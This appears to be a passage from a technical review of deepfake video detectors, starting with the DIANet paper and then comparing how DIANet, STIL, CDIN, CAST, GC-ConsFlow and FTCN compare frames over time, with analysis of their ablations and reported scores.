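In a second ablation, Hu and colleagues keep both branches but drop parts of the face from the LAB. AUC on LQ is 95.23% with all four regions, 94.54% without the eyes, 94.58% without the nose and 94.90% without the mouth. They conclude that every region helps. They chose the eyes and mouth because blinking and speaking move them, and the nose because artifacts from the eyes and mouth often spread into it.

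Removing the mouth box lowers the score by only a third of a point, which is surprising because speech moves the mouth more than any other part of the face and NeuralTextures alters only the mouth. Real mouths may change so much between frames that a fake one stands out less, or the GCB and the nearby nose box may already cover the mouth. Scores for each type of fake would help decide between these explanations, but the paper gives only the total.

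The ablation shows that extra boxes help, but it doesn't include a cheek or forehead box, so it can't show whether the eyes, nose and mouth are better choices than other patches of the same size. Later detectors such as *Region-Aware Temporal Inconsistency Learning for DeepFake Video Detection* (2022) let the network learn which regions to treat differently.

The differences between regions are also smaller than those between the paper's own totals for the complete network. On LQ, it scores 95.23% in the region test, an average of 95.39% in the branch test and 94.5% in the comparison with other detectors. If the network and the real frames are the same, the total over all fakes should equal the average of the four types, weighted by how many frames each contributes. If NeuralTextures supplied 26.5% of the fake frames instead of 25%, 95.39% would become 95.23%, but reaching 94.5% would take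 a share of about a third. A different training run or sample of frames seems more likely, and if either can shift the total by 0.9 points, a loss of 0.33 points without the mouth means little.

### How far apart the two frames should be

Hu and colleagues tried reference frames from 1 to 30 frames away. The spacing did not affect performance much, but gaps of 5 to 15 frames worked best, so the frames they call "adjacent" can be half a second apart. They reason that over a smaller gap the pixels change too little to reveal an inconsistency, and that over a larger gap the person may have done something else.

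The point about large gaps between frames is plausible. Neighbouring positions in the feature map are eight pixels apart. If a turning head moves the nose by one pixel per frame within the 224-pixel crop, the nose shifts by an eighth of a position after one frame, nearly two positions after 15 frames and nearly four after 30.

The point about small gaps depends on how the errors behave. Let σ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the error that the manipulation tool makes in one frame, and let ρ_k be the correlation between errors k frames apart. The typical difference between the errors in two frames is then

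σ √(2(1 − ρ_k))

If every frame has its own independent error, ρ_k is zero and the typical difference is 1.41σ at any spacing. Consecutive frames would then be the best choice, because natural movement grows with the gap. But if errors persist across frames, a wider gap reveals more of them. With a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames that fades at a steady rate, the typical difference is 0.45σ after one frame, 1.14σ after ten, 1.26σ after 15 and 1.38σ after 30. A gap of about ten frames would then catch most of the mismatch before natural movement became the larger part of the difference. Persistent errors are plausible for an autoencoder, which will often turn two nearly identical inputs into two nearly identical faces, errors included.

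Later experiments have given mixed results. Xu, Pedersen and Raja (2025), in *VoD*, subtracted each face crop from the next one and gave a video network 16 of these differences at a time. They trained it only on the HQ Deepfakes videos, tested it on all four types of fake, and tried intervals of one to six between the subtracted frames.

| Interval in frames | Deepfakes (trained on) | FaceSwap (new to the network) | Average of all four types |
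|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.28 | 78.95 | 76.89 |
| 2 | 98.96 | 71.36 | 71.35 |
| 3 | 99.15 | 67.93 | 70.28 |
| 4 | 99.12 | 66.10 | 70.98 |
| 5 | 98.25 | 69.14 | 70.41 |
| 6 | 98.88 | 64.36 | 72.06 |

Consecutive frames gave the best average by almost five points. FaceSwap accounts for about three quarters of the drop between intervals one and six, while the Face2Face results barely differ (62.68% against 62.39%). Close frames helped when the fakes were unfamiliar, but the interval made almost no difference on the type of fake that the network had trained on. That agrees with the weak effect Hu and colleagues saw, if they too tested on the types they had trained on.

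The experiment by Xu and colleagues changes the length of the clip as well as the spacing between frames, though. Seventeen frames span about half a second at an interval of one and more than three seconds at an interval of six. A longer clip contains more head movement and more changes of expression, so the drop could come from either the spacing or the length.

Two papers from 2022 make a general case for using closely spaced frames. Gu, Chen and colleagues propose in *Delving into the Local* that frame-by-frame manipulation is easiest to see in densely sampled frames, and *Region-Aware Temporal Inconsistency Learning for DeepFake Video Detection* warns that a large stride between frames may miss subtle traces. Both object to detectors that sample a few frames across the whole video, which can leave gaps far wider than DIANet's, so their argument doesn't count against a gap of ten frames.

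*Distinguish Any Fake Videos* (2024) found evidence for wider gaps between frames in tests on fully generated videos. It estimated optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between two frames. A larger interval improved detection on videos from unfamiliar sources, while a smaller one fitted the familiar data better, which is the reverse of the pattern in *VoD*.

The detector in *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (Gupta, Mandloi and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model to predict the features of later frames from those of earlier ones, and measures how far the predictions miss. The model turns 16 frames into eight time steps. Predicting the last two steps in one pass and the last four in another gave an average AUC of 89.0% on four datasets not used in training. Predicting only the last two steps gave 87.0%, and predicting only the last four gave 86.3%. Adding a third prediction,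 of the last six steps, to the original two lowered the average to 86.0%, perhaps because a six-step prediction has only two steps of context. Almost every other change that Gupta and colleagues tried also lowered the average by two to three points, including changes in opposite directions to the same setting. They may have tuned the detector well, or the reported version may have been a lucky run among many.

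The best spacing seems to depend on the detector and on the fakes, so 5 to 15 frames is a reasonable setting for DIANet but may not suit other detectors or other deepfakes. It is unclear whether Hu and colleagues retrained the network at each spacing. If they changed the gap only at test time, a network trained on gaps of 5 to 15 frames would be expected to do best at those gaps. A network that made little use of the reference frame would also produce the same flat results.

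### Results on lightly compressed video and on DFDC-preview

Hu and colleagues also compared DIANet with other detectors. The strongest competing detectors on HQ video were F3-Net, which looks for traces of manipulation in the frequency content of single images, and Two-branch, a recurrent network that amplifies artifacts and suppresses the ordinary content of the face. On DFDC-preview, they compared DIANet with XceptionNet and with their own reconstruction of Sabir and colleagues' recurrent network.

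| Detector | HQ accuracy | HQ AUC | DFDC-preview accuracy | DFDC-preview AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | – | – | 78.74 | 82.41 |
| XceptionNet | 95.04 | 96.3 | 82.87 | 86.96 |
| F3-Net | 97.31 | 98.1 | – | – |
| Two-branch | – | 98.7 | – | – |
| DIANet | 96.37 | 98.8 | 85.83 | 90.54 |

On HQ, DIANet's AUC is 0.1 points higher than Two-branch's, a difference too small to count as a lead. DIANet has a higher AUC than F3-Net but lower accuracy, with about a third more errors (3.63% against 2.69%). For comparison, Xu and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 98.89% to 99.53% for their AUC of 99.28% on Deepfakes, which is several times wider than the gap between DIANet and Two-branch. Hu and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor the spread over repeated runs.

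The margin on DFDC-preview is larger, at 3.6 points of AUC over XceptionNet, but that comparison leaves out F3-Net and Two-branch. Accuracy is hard to interpret there because the dataset is unbalanced. Hu and colleagues count 855 real and 3,618 fake videos, so if the test set had the same mix, a program that called every video fake would be right 81% of the time. The recurrent network would do worse than that program, and XceptionNet would do only two points better.

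Detection scores also shift with details that have little to do with a detector's central idea. *DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 detectors with the same face crops, number of frames per video and scoring method. XceptionNet reached a frame-level AUC of 96.37% on HQ, which matches the figure in the table above. F3-Net reached 96.35%, so its lead of 1.8 points over XceptionNet disappeared. Replacing a single layer in a ResNet, the family on which DIANet's extractor is based, raised AUC on HQ from 84.93% to 89.68%. Turning off the usual random alterations of the training images, such as blurring and rotation, added about two points for two of the detectors. DIANet's cross-reference module also added about two points, though on LQ. That gain was measured within one network, which holds most of these details constant, but DIANet's lead over other people's detectors could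 partly come from them.

By 2025 the HQ comparison was no longer very useful for ranking detectors. Xu and colleagues reported an AUC of 99.53% and listed three image-based detectors above 99%. One of those, RECCE, scored 96.21% when Yan and colleagues ran it.

### Code and replication

The DIANet paper does not link to any code, and there does not seem to be a public repository, so readers cannot resolve the points where its equations, text and diagram disagree.

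No independent replication appears to exist either. Yan and colleagues' benchmark focused on single images and left out temporal detectors. They rebuilt five detectors whose code was unpublished, but DIANet was not one of them.

DIANet appears in the results tables of later papers, but its scores in two of them seem to be copied from Hu and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm the original results. *Delving into the Local* and *Region-Aware Temporal Inconsistency Learning for DeepFake Video Detection* both mark re-implemented methods, and neither marks DIANet. Its score on DFDC, 0.8583, is also identical to the accuracy that Hu and colleagues published. *Delving into the Local* lists an AUC of 0.9040 for DIANet on the Deepfakes part of FF++. That number matches the score Hu and colleagues got by training DIANet on HQ and testing it on LQ with all four types of fake, so it seems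 to be under the wrong heading.

Anyone rebuilding the network would have to guess the size of the boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, the changes to the standard ResNet, and whether the extractor was pre-trained on other images. Yan and colleagues found that such pre-training raised XceptionNet's score on DFDC-preview by about ten points.

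## How do other networks compare neighbouring frames?

DIANet relates two frames through learned similarity scores. Other detectors subtract one frame's feature map from the next, or run the whole face and part of the face through separate streams that exchange information. A few estimate how the face moved and examine the differences between frames that this movement doesn't explain. Most of the experiments use FF++, whose fakes date from 2019, so the results are a poor guide to how well a design would catch a current fake, though they help to judge which parts of the design contribute to detection.

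### Subtracting one frame from the next

Gu and colleagues published STIL (Spatiotemporal Inconsistency Learning) in the same year as DIANet. It is a set of layers that replaces the middle convolution in every block of a ResNet-50, and it splits the channels of its input into halves. One half goes through layers that treat each frame separately and can pick up flaws such as a blended border. The other half goes to a temporal part, which subtracts neighbouring frames:

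s_t = Conv(x_{t+1}) − x_t

Here x_t and x_{t+1} are the features of two successive sampled frames, after a layer has reduced the number of channels to one sixteenth. Conv is a small learned filter. One copy of the calculation mixes each value with those directly above and below it, and a second copy mixes it with those to its left and right.

The filter can make the subtraction less sensitive to small movements. Suppose a column of five positions holds (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the feature moves down one position in the next frame, giving (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Plain subtraction gives (0, 0, −1, 1, 0), whose absolute values add up to 2, whereas a feature that stays still gives only zeros. If Conv first averages each value in the next frame with its two neighbours, the moved feature gives (0, 0, −0.67, 0.33, 0.33) and the still one gives (0, 0.33, −0.67, 0.33, 0). The absolute values add up to 1.33 in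 both cases, so the shift no longer changes the total. Training sets the actual weights, which need not be a plain average.

A few more layers widen the area that each value covers. A sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, then turns the results into two confidence maps, F_h and F_w, one for each direction. The output is

Y = ½ (F_h + F_w) ⊙ X

where X is the temporal half of the input. As in DIANet's global branch, the comparison only reweights features that the network already has. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so a position with no measured change keeps half its strength. A difference of +2 gives a weight of 0.88 and a difference of −2 gives 0.12. If the layers in between leave the sign alone, a feature that grows between two frames and one that fades by the same amount get opposite treatment, although both could be signs of manipulation. The later layers have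 to sort this out.

Gu and colleagues tested the parts of STIL on LQ video. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Version | Deepfakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame part only | 95.36 | 85.00 | 92.86 | 81.78 |
| Temporal part only | 94.64 | 82.14 | 88.21 | 77.86 |
| Complete, plain subtraction | 98.21 | 92.14 | 97.14 | 87.50 |
| Complete, both directions | 98.21 | 92.14 | 97.14 | 91.78 |

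Taking differences along two directions made no difference on three of the four forgery types. On NeuralTextures it raised accuracy by 4.28 points, more than either direction did alone (88.93% and 87.86%). Nearly all these accuracies are multiples of 1/280, which fits the usual FF++ test set of 140 real and 140 fake videos for each type. If so, the gain on NeuralTextures is 12 videos, with errors falling from 35 to 23. This gain is worth taking seriously, but a second training run could shrink it.

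The temporal part alone does worse than the single-frame part on every type. Together they do much better than either alone, so the differences between frames seem to contain information that the single-frame features lack.

STIL can detect things that DIANet's module would probably miss, because its comparison preserves position, whereas the matrix product in DIANet's global branch sums over the positions of the target face. STIL also starts comparing at the first stage of the ResNet, where neighbouring positions are four pixels apart, half the spacing in DIANet's single comparison. However, STIL's subtraction only relates places that nearly coincide in the two crops. If a turning head moves the nose three positions sideways, STIL's early blocks subtract nose from cheek, while the boxes in DIANet's local branch move with the nose. That branch can also relate the left eye in one frame to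 the right eye in another, which a subtraction cannot do.

The frames compared here are "successive" only in a loose sense. Gu and colleagues spread 8 frames evenly over each video in training and 16 in testing. In a ten-second clip of 300 frames, the training frames are about 38 frames apart, or 1.25 seconds, which is long enough for a person to finish a word and turn away. Gu and colleagues motivate the design with position jitter, but over such gaps much of the difference between frames must come from ordinary movement, so it is not clear that the temporal part learned to detect jitter.

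### Runs of consecutive frames

Members of the same group criticised STIL's sampling in *Delving into the Local*, where Gu and colleagues replaced isolated frames with snippets. A snippet is a run of four consecutive frames, which lasts about a tenth of a second. The network takes four snippets per video in training and eight in testing, spread evenly over the clip. Within a snippet it subtracts in both directions of time:

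D_{t,t+1} = F_t − Conv(F_{t+1})

D_{t+1,t} = F_{t+1} − Conv(F_t)

F_t is the feature map of frame t, and Conv now mixes a neighbourhood of 3 by 3 positions. Without the filter, the second difference would be the first with its sign reversed, and computing both would be pointless. The rest resembles STIL: the network processes the differences along the vertical and horizontal directions, and sigmoids turn them into two attention maps, A_h and A_w. The output is

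O = K ⊗ (A_h ⊙ A_w ⊙ X + X)

Adding X preserves the original features even where the attention is zero. K is a short filter that blends features across a snippet's frames. The network computes K's weights separately for each input, so the blend can differ between videos.

A second module passes information between snippets. It averages the features over all positions, which leaves one set of numbers per frame, then takes two-way differences between neighbouring snippets and adds them together. The addition creates a problem if the two filters share their weights, as the printed equations suggest, since they use the same symbol for both. The sum then simplifies to

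(F_u + F_{u+1}) − Conv(F_u + F_{u+1})

where u and u+1 are neighbouring snippets. Only the total of the two snippets remains. A feature that drops from 3 in one snippet to 1 in the next gives the same result as a feature that stays at 2. With separate filters for the two directions, the change would survive to some extent. The paper does not settle which it is, and the module has another branch that relates the snippets without any subtraction.

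On LQ video, a plain ResNet-50 averaged 91.6% accuracy over the four types. Adding the module within snippets raised this to 94.6%, adding the module between snippets raised it to 93.9%, and adding both raised it to 96.8%. Gu and colleagues also removed the two-way differences, the split into directions and the learned filter K, then restored them one at a time in that order. The average rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, 95.7% and 96.8%. The two-way differences therefore account for about one point, or about 11 of the 1,120 videos, and the learned blending over time contributes about as much. The paper's text gives K's gain on NeuralTextures as about four points, but its table shows 1.4.

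Where the comparison took place in the network also mattered. The average was 95.8% with the modules in only the first two stages of the ResNet, which have the finest grids, and 94.4% with them in only the last two. This difference suggests a weakness in DIANet's single comparison near the end of the network, although DIANet's extractor keeps more positions at that point than a standard ResNet does.

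A snippet can show a glitch together with the frame immediately before or after it, which a random pair of frames 5 to 15 apart cannot. If a swapped face slips for a single frame, the snippet shows it slip and return, which real heads do not do. A pair shows only two states of the face, and the second could simply be where the head moved next. DIANet's wider gap is better for slow errors. The snippet network has to catch those with its coarser comparison between snippets, which has already averaged away the location.

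Gu, Yao and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Contrastive Inconsistency Learning for Deepfake Video Detection*, a follow-up from 2022, kept the snippets and changed how the network divides the face. It computes a motion value at each position by comparing it with the nine nearest positions in the previous frame and the nine nearest in the next one:

M(p₀) = Σ w_p [X_{t−1}(p₀ + p) − X_t(p₀)] + Σ w_p [X_{t+1}(p₀ + p) − X_t(p₀)] + Σ w_p X_t(p₀ + p)

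The sums run over the 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and the w_p are learned weights. If the skin at p₀ has moved by one position, one of the nine differences in each sum is close to zero, so the network has the information to allow for the shift. It uses these values to sort all positions into eight groups and applies a different filter over time to each group. Unlike DIANet's boxes, these groups follow the movement, so they can include a forehead or a jaw, and they do not depend on landmarks.

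The follow-up also deals with fakes in which only some frames are manipulated. It trains the network to make snippets from different real videos similar to one another and dissimilar from snippets of fake videos. A snippet from a fake video may be genuine, so the loss multiplies its contribution by ((1 − φ)/2)², where φ is its cosine similarity to a real snippet. At a similarity of 0.9 the weight is 0.0025, and at −0.5 it is 0.56. Snippets that look real therefore hardly count as examples of fakes, and these include convincing fakes, which are some of the hardest examples.

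### Separate streams for the whole face and its parts

DIANet's team adapted its approach to federated learning in *Dynamic-Aware Federated Learning for Face Forgery Video Detection* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022). The detector is meant for organisations that cannot pool their videos for privacy reasons. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a server, which combines the copies. As in DIANet, the detector takes adjacent frames. One branch works on the whole face, and the other on how the key regions change between frames. The paper reports results competitive with those of detectors trained on one central collection.

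In *Exploiting Complementary Dynamic Incoherence for DeepFake Video Detection*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2023) keep the whole-face and local branches but criticise DIANet for using two randomly chosen frames, which cannot show abnormal changes over a longer time, and for merely stacking the two branches' outputs just before the classifier. Their network, CDIN, processes 16 consecutive frames in two streams that exchange information along the way. One stream takes the whole face and uses attention, first between the same place in different frames and then between different places in the same frame. The other takes a 64 by 128 pixel crop of the mouth and applies convolutions over both time and space.

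After each of the first two stages, the mouth stream supplies weights between 0 and 1 that emphasise parts of the mouth area in the face stream. The face stream in turn adds a summary of the whole face to the mouth features. After the last stage the streams exchange information by cross-attention:

A = softmax(X_q X_m)

X_out = A X_v + X

X holds the features of the whole face, X_q and X_v are transformed copies of it, and X_m is a single vector per frame, the average of the mouth features. A further layer adjusts the size of A X_v before the addition. The sizes in the paper show that A has one number for each face position in each frame, and each number multiplies the vector at its position. The mouth stream therefore only determines which face positions count more, whereas cross-attention normally brings in vectors from the other stream. This is similar to the heatmaps in DIANet's global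 branch, with the mouth in place of the reference frame. The calculation runs separately for each frame, so it compares the mouth with the rest of the face at one moment, and all comparison over time happens inside the two streams.

CDIN's advantage over DIANet is that it takes 16 frames as input instead of two. If the teeth disappear for two frames in the middle of a word, a run of 16 frames can show them disappearing and returning. A pair of frames can show only that the teeth are visible in one frame and not in the other, which also happens whenever a person closes their mouth. But CDIN has no local stream for the eyes and nose, so it relies on the face stream alone to detect a flickering eyelid.

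It is unclear how much the exchange helps, because Wang and colleagues report two different sets of scores for the single streams. In the ablation, the whole-face stream alone averages 0.942 on the four types of fake, the mouth stream alone 0.931, and the complete network 0.970. In a separate comparison of candidate networks for each stream, the same whole-face network scores 0.974 alone and the same mouth network 0.972. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Against the higher scores, the exchange adds nothing on the types of fake that the network trained on, though it still helps on other collections.

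Yue, Chen and Fu (2024), in *Local Region Frequency Guided Dynamic Inconsistency Network for Deepfake Video Detection*, combine a whole-face network, similar in purpose to the others, with a second module that extracts how the frequency content of the eyes and mouth changes over time. Frequency here means how quickly brightness varies across a picture. A smooth cheek has mostly low frequencies, while eyelashes and the edges of teeth have high ones. The module then aligns its regions with the corresponding parts of the whole-face features and steers the network towards them. A frequency description could reveal that an eye turns from sharp to soft between frames even if its shape and colour stay the same. DIANet receives the same pixels and could in principle learn this too, but its design does not specifically guide it to do so.

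### Cross-attention between space and time

Thakre, Nagwekar and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, split the work differently, with one set of features for what the face looks like and another for how it changes. An EfficientNet, another standard image network, turns each of 16 evenly spaced frames into a feature map. For the temporal side, CAST averages each map over all positions, which leaves one vector per frame, and a transformer relates the 16 vectors to one another. For the spatial side, it keeps the positions but averages over the frames:

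S_mean = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₆) / 16

Cross-attention then combines the two:

Ẑ = softmax(Z W_Q (S_mean W_K)ᵀ / √d) S_mean W_V

Z holds the temporal vectors, W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned weights, and d is the length of the vectors. CAST scores each frame's vector for similarity with every position of the averaged face, then uses these scores to compute a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. It adds the result to Z, averages over the frames and classifies the video.

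Thakre and colleagues argue that this lets the temporal features find the places where flickering eyes or warped lips appear, but the averaging makes that difficult. An EfficientNet normally reduces a 224-pixel face to 7 by 7 positions, so if a feature at one eye rises by 1 in a single frame, that frame's temporal vector rises by only 1/49, or 0.02. The same change raises the averaged face by 1/16, or 0.06. The location of the change is therefore kept only in the spatial features, and its timing only in the temporal ones. The network never compares the eye in one frame with the eye in the next, as DIANet's local branch does. Unlike DIANet, CAST uses the order of the frames and covers the whole clip, which should help with changes that affect the entire face, such as a shift in overall skin tone.

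Removing the cross-attention lowered AUC from 98.98% to 98.12% on HQ video, and by up to 12 points on datasets that CAST had not been trained on. Swapping the roles, so that positions on the face selected among the frames, gave 97.93% on HQ. Thakre and colleagues take this as evidence that temporal features should do the selecting. Nearly every variant they tried scored worse than the final one on all the test sets, which could also mean that they tuned the final version more carefully.

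Other experiments on the direction of exchange gave mixed results. In STIL, passing single-frame information to the temporal part raised accuracy on NeuralTextures from 88.57% to 91.78%, but passing information the other way lowered accuracy on Deepfakes by two points. In CDIN, the whole-face stream averaged 0.953 on FF++ whether the exchange ran one way or both ways. The best direction may depend on what each stream lacks, in which case there is no reason to expect a general rule.

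Wide frame spacing limits CAST in the same way it limits STIL. In a ten-second clip, CAST's sampled frames are about 19 frames apart, and Thakre and colleagues say memory constraints forced them to use so few.

### Separating natural movement from artefacts

Natural movement is a problem for all these comparisons. Take a row of pixels that crosses the edge of a lip, with skin of brightness 180 and lip of brightness 100:

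| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| First frame | 180, 180, 180, 100, 100, 100 |
| Next frame, lip moved by one pixel | 180, 180, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Next frame, lip moved and its texture darker | 180, 180, 85, 85, 85, 85 |

The second row contains no artefact, but subtracting it from the first gives a difference of 80 at the edge because the lip has moved. In the third row a fake texture has also darkened the lip by 15, so subtraction gives 95 at the edge and 15 over the rest of the lip. Movement accounts for 80 of that 95. If the detector had first shifted the lip by one pixel, the second row would have given zeros and the third row would have given only the artefact, a difference of 15 everywhere on the lip.

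Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GC-ConsFlow*, carry out this shift with optical flow, which a network called FlowNet estimates from frame I_t to frame I_{t+1}. GC-ConsFlow then builds a predicted version of the next frame, I′_{t+1}, by fetching each pixel from the place in I_t that the flow indicates. That place usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest ones, giving more weight to the closer ones. What remains is the residual:

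R = | I′_{t+1} − I_{t+1} |

The printed formulas for the shift cannot be the ones the program uses. Their coordinates should go from −1 at one edge of the picture to 1 at the other, but the printed grid goes from 0 to 2. The next step cuts off everything above 1, which would displace three quarters of the pixels. The printed scaling is also wrong. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would turn a movement of two pixels into one of about 0.004 pixels, so the prediction would hardly allow for movement. The description in words is clear, and the mistakes are probably only in the write-up.

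GC-ConsFlow feeds the residuals and histograms of oriented gradients to an XceptionNet. The histograms record the strength of edges in each of nine directions within each small block of a picture. A second XceptionNet, with an added attention module, processes the frames themselves. Chen and colleagues report the following accuracies on LQ video, in percent.

| Input | Deepfakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
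|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences without flow | 83.05 | 74.10 | 82.04 | 62.90 |
| Differences with flow | 86.40 | 75.50 | 84.60 | 63.78 |
| Differences with flow, plus gradients | 86.86 | 76.29 | 85.01 | 66.76 |
| Frames only | 94.04 | 86.79 | 92.37 | 76.16 |
| Complete network | 94.82 | 87.21 | 93.83 | 78.49 |

Allowing for movement helps on every type, by about two points on average. But the differences alone remain 7 to 10 points behind the frames alone, even with the gradients, which describe edges within single frames and so don't compare frames over time. Adding the whole motion stream to the frame stream gains 1.25 points on average. The experiment may not quite test the formula above because, according to the text, the second row uses differences between adjacent reconstructed frames, not the residual between a reconstructed frame and the real one.

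GC-ConsFlow explicitly allows for movement, whereas DIANet leaves its classifier to learn about movement from examples. If a swapped face jumps three pixels because of a landmark error, GC-ConsFlow's flow estimate will probably follow the jump as if the head had moved, leaving a residual close to zero. The residual therefore loses most position jitter and mainly shows texture changes. DIANet's global branch makes no such correction, so it may still register the jump. Some natural movement still leaves a large residual in GC-ConsFlow, even in a genuine video. When a mouth opens, the teeth that appear were not visible in the previous frame, so there are no matching pixels to fetch. The same happens when an eyelid lifts. DIANet's designers expected signs of forgery in these same parts of the face.

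Yin, Lu and colleagues (2023) tackled the same problem without estimating flow, in *Dynamic Difference Learning with Spatio-Temporal Correlation for Deepfake Video Detection*. Their network takes differences between frames over short and long ranges. It then removes the differences caused by facial movement, using a denoising step and self-attention, which relates all positions of the features to one another. Another module combines the remaining differences across several directions and scales. Unlike a flow network, which learns about movement from examples of moving objects, this network has to learn what counts as natural movement from the labels "real" and "fake". That could help with jitter, because training gives it no reason to treat a jump that occurs only in fakes as natural movement. But it could equally learn to treat as natural movement any differences between frames that the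 training fakes happen to share with real videos.

Chen and colleagues reran this method and found it weaker than their own GC-ConsFlow on every type of fake. On LQ video it scored 92.27% on Deepfakes and 70.88% on NeuralTextures, against 94.82% and 78.49% for GC-ConsFlow. A rerun by a competing team is weak evidence, and the comparison leaves out the subtraction networks. On the LQ NeuralTextures videos, the published accuracy is 91.78% for STIL, 94.28% for the snippet network and 87.50% even for the plain ResNet-50 in *Delving into the Local*. The teams divided the videos differently and sampled different numbers of frames, so the designs may not account for the whole gap. Still, there is no good evidence that allowing for movement with optical flow beats subtracting feature maps.

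A detector can also use the optical flow itself. *Deepfake Video Detection through Optical Flow based CNN* (Amerini, Galteri and colleagues, 2019) gives flow fields to an image network. *DIP* (2024) plots the flow of a real clip and a fake one, with horizontal and vertical displacements in different colours, to motivate a detector that models space and time together. A flow field preserves the jitter that GC-ConsFlow's residual removes, because the displacements differ across the swapped face's border. It contains little information about texture, so a nostril shadow that sharpens and blurs in place would hardly show up in it.

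## What does a longer run of frames show that a pair cannot?

Suppose one pixel on a synthetic cheek cycles through the brightness values 100, 102, 100 and 98 while the skin around it stays at 100. DIANet compares a frame with a reference frame 5 to 15 frames away. At a gap of 8 or 12 the pixel always has the same value in both frames, at 6, 10 or 14 it has the same value half the time, and at an odd gap it differs by 2. If all 11 gaps are equally likely, the pixel has the same value in both frames of about a third of pairs, and comparing those frames does not reveal the flicker.

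A pair of frames can give only weak evidence of a fake, because flicker and a real change in lighting can produce similar differences. For example, a real cheek that turns slowly towards a lamp and brightens by a quarter of a level per frame changes by 2.25 levels over nine frames, which is close to the 2-level change of a flickering pixel.

With 32 frames, a Fourier transform separates them easily. It measures how strongly a series of numbers repeats at each of a set of rates:

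F(k) = | v₀ + v₁e^(−2πik/32) + … + v₃₁e^(−2πi·31k/32) |

Here v₀ to v₃₁ are the pixel's 32 values, and k, the bin, is the number of cycles in the clip. For k = 8, the transform compares the series with waves that repeat every four frames. Multiplying one of these waves, 0, 1, 0, −1, by the flicker's differences from 100, which are 0, 2, 0, −2, gives 0, 2, 0, 2. These products add up to 4 per cycle, so over eight cycles they produce a peak of magnitude 32 at bin 8, or 7.5 cycles per second. The brightening cheek gives about 41 at bin 1 and only about 6 at bin 8.

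The peak also stands out more from noise as the run gets longer. For this flicker, its magnitude equals the number of frames, N, while random noise with a standard deviation of 2 typically has a magnitude of about 2√N. With eight frames, the peak is 8 and the noise about 6; with 32 frames, the peak is 32 and the noise about 11.

A longer run can also show whether movement is steady, as with the four-frame snippets of Gu and colleagues. The detector in *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* uses this by predicting later frames from earlier ones. Its training pushes the prediction errors of fake clips above those of real ones by a set margin, and removing the margin lowered average AUC by 4.3 points. Reversing the margin, requiring larger errors for real clips, lowered it by only 2.2 points. The benefit may therefore come partly from forcing the two classes apart, and less from fakes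 being harder to predict.

### A network that looks along time

General-purpose video networks use filters that span both time and space, for example 3 by 3 positions in each of three frames. Zheng and colleagues argue that these networks tend to rely on single-frame flaws such as blended borders, which are usually more obvious than flicker but vary between manipulation tools.

Their fully temporal convolution network (FTCN) starts from a 3D version of ResNet-50 and shrinks the spatial size of every filter to 1 × 1. A filter of 3 × 3 × 3 becomes 3 × 1 × 1, which covers one position over three frames, as in the flicker example. Where the original network would skip positions to make its grid coarser, FTCN keeps the largest value in each small window. This pooling still gives the network some spatial information, and a filter on a single pixel can still respond to an odd skin colour, but edges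 and textures are much harder to detect.

FTCN takes 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and reduces them to 16 time steps of 7 by 7 positions. Averaging over the positions leaves 16 vectors of 2,048 values. A small transformer uses attention to relate these vectors to one another, and a classifier turns its output into the probability that the clip is fake. Zheng and colleagues added the transformer to catch slow changes, such as a wrinkle or mole that gradually appears and disappears, which might differ very little between two frames half a second apart.

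The layer sizes suggest that the convolutions alone could cover the whole clip, since a value in the last layer can draw on up to 64 frames. But Zheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that convolutions handle distant frames poorly in practice. Adding one transformer layer raised average AUC from 97.5% to 98.9%, with most of the gain on FaceSwap (95.9% to 99.6%). A second layer lowered the average to 98.5%, and a third lowered it to 98.2%.

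To test the 1 × 1 filters, they trained several variants on only the Face2Face videos of FF++ and tested them on all four types of fake.

| Network | Average AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Filters over the picture only | 77.7 |
| Ordinary 3D ResNet-50 | 90.3 |
| Ordinary 3D ResNet-50, cut to FTCN's size | 89.6 |
| FTCN with 5 × 5 positions in the first layer | 95.1 |
| FTCN with 3 × 3 positions in the first layer | 96.8 |
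| FTCN on clips with scrambled pixels | 95.8 |
| FTCN | 97.5 |

The smaller ordinary network's result rules out the idea that FTCN does better simply because it has fewer weights to overfit. Two other variants were exactly FTCN's size, but their filters ran down or across the picture instead of along time, and they scored 77.1% and 83.4%. FTCN lost less than two points on the scrambled clips, in which every frame's pixels were rearranged in the same way. This destroyed the face but preserved how each pixel changed over time.

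These averages include Face2Face, on which every network in the table scored 100%. On the three unfamiliar types alone, FTCN averages 96.6% and the ordinary 3D network 87.0%. Zheng and colleagues also chose each network's best training checkpoint by its score on validation videos of all four types, so the "unfamiliar" fakes slightly influenced the result.

*AltFreezing for More General Video Face Forgery Detection* (2023) argues that a detector without spatial information may generalise worse, and proposes using both spatial and temporal information. Some results in *DIP* support this. Its detector is a transformer built from repeated units, each with some layers of attention within frames and some over time. After training on FF++, it scored 79.7% on Celeb-DF v2 with one layer within frames and three over time, and 88.3% with three within frames and one over time. FTCN's restriction on spatial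 information seems to solve a problem with ordinary 3D networks, and other designs may not need it.

### Does the number of frames matter by itself?

Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of extra frames by varying only the clip length in FTCN without the transformer. This is a cleaner test than comparing FTCN with DIANet, because those two methods differ in many ways. Average AUC was 87.7% with 8 frames, 96.4% with 16, 97.5% with 32 and 97.9% with 64, so most of the benefit came from the step from 8 to 16. On Face2Face, the type of fake used for training, 8 frames already gave 99.8%, so the extra frames helped almost entirely with unfamiliar fakes. Very long clips also create a practical problem, because a single crop has to contain the face while the head moves.

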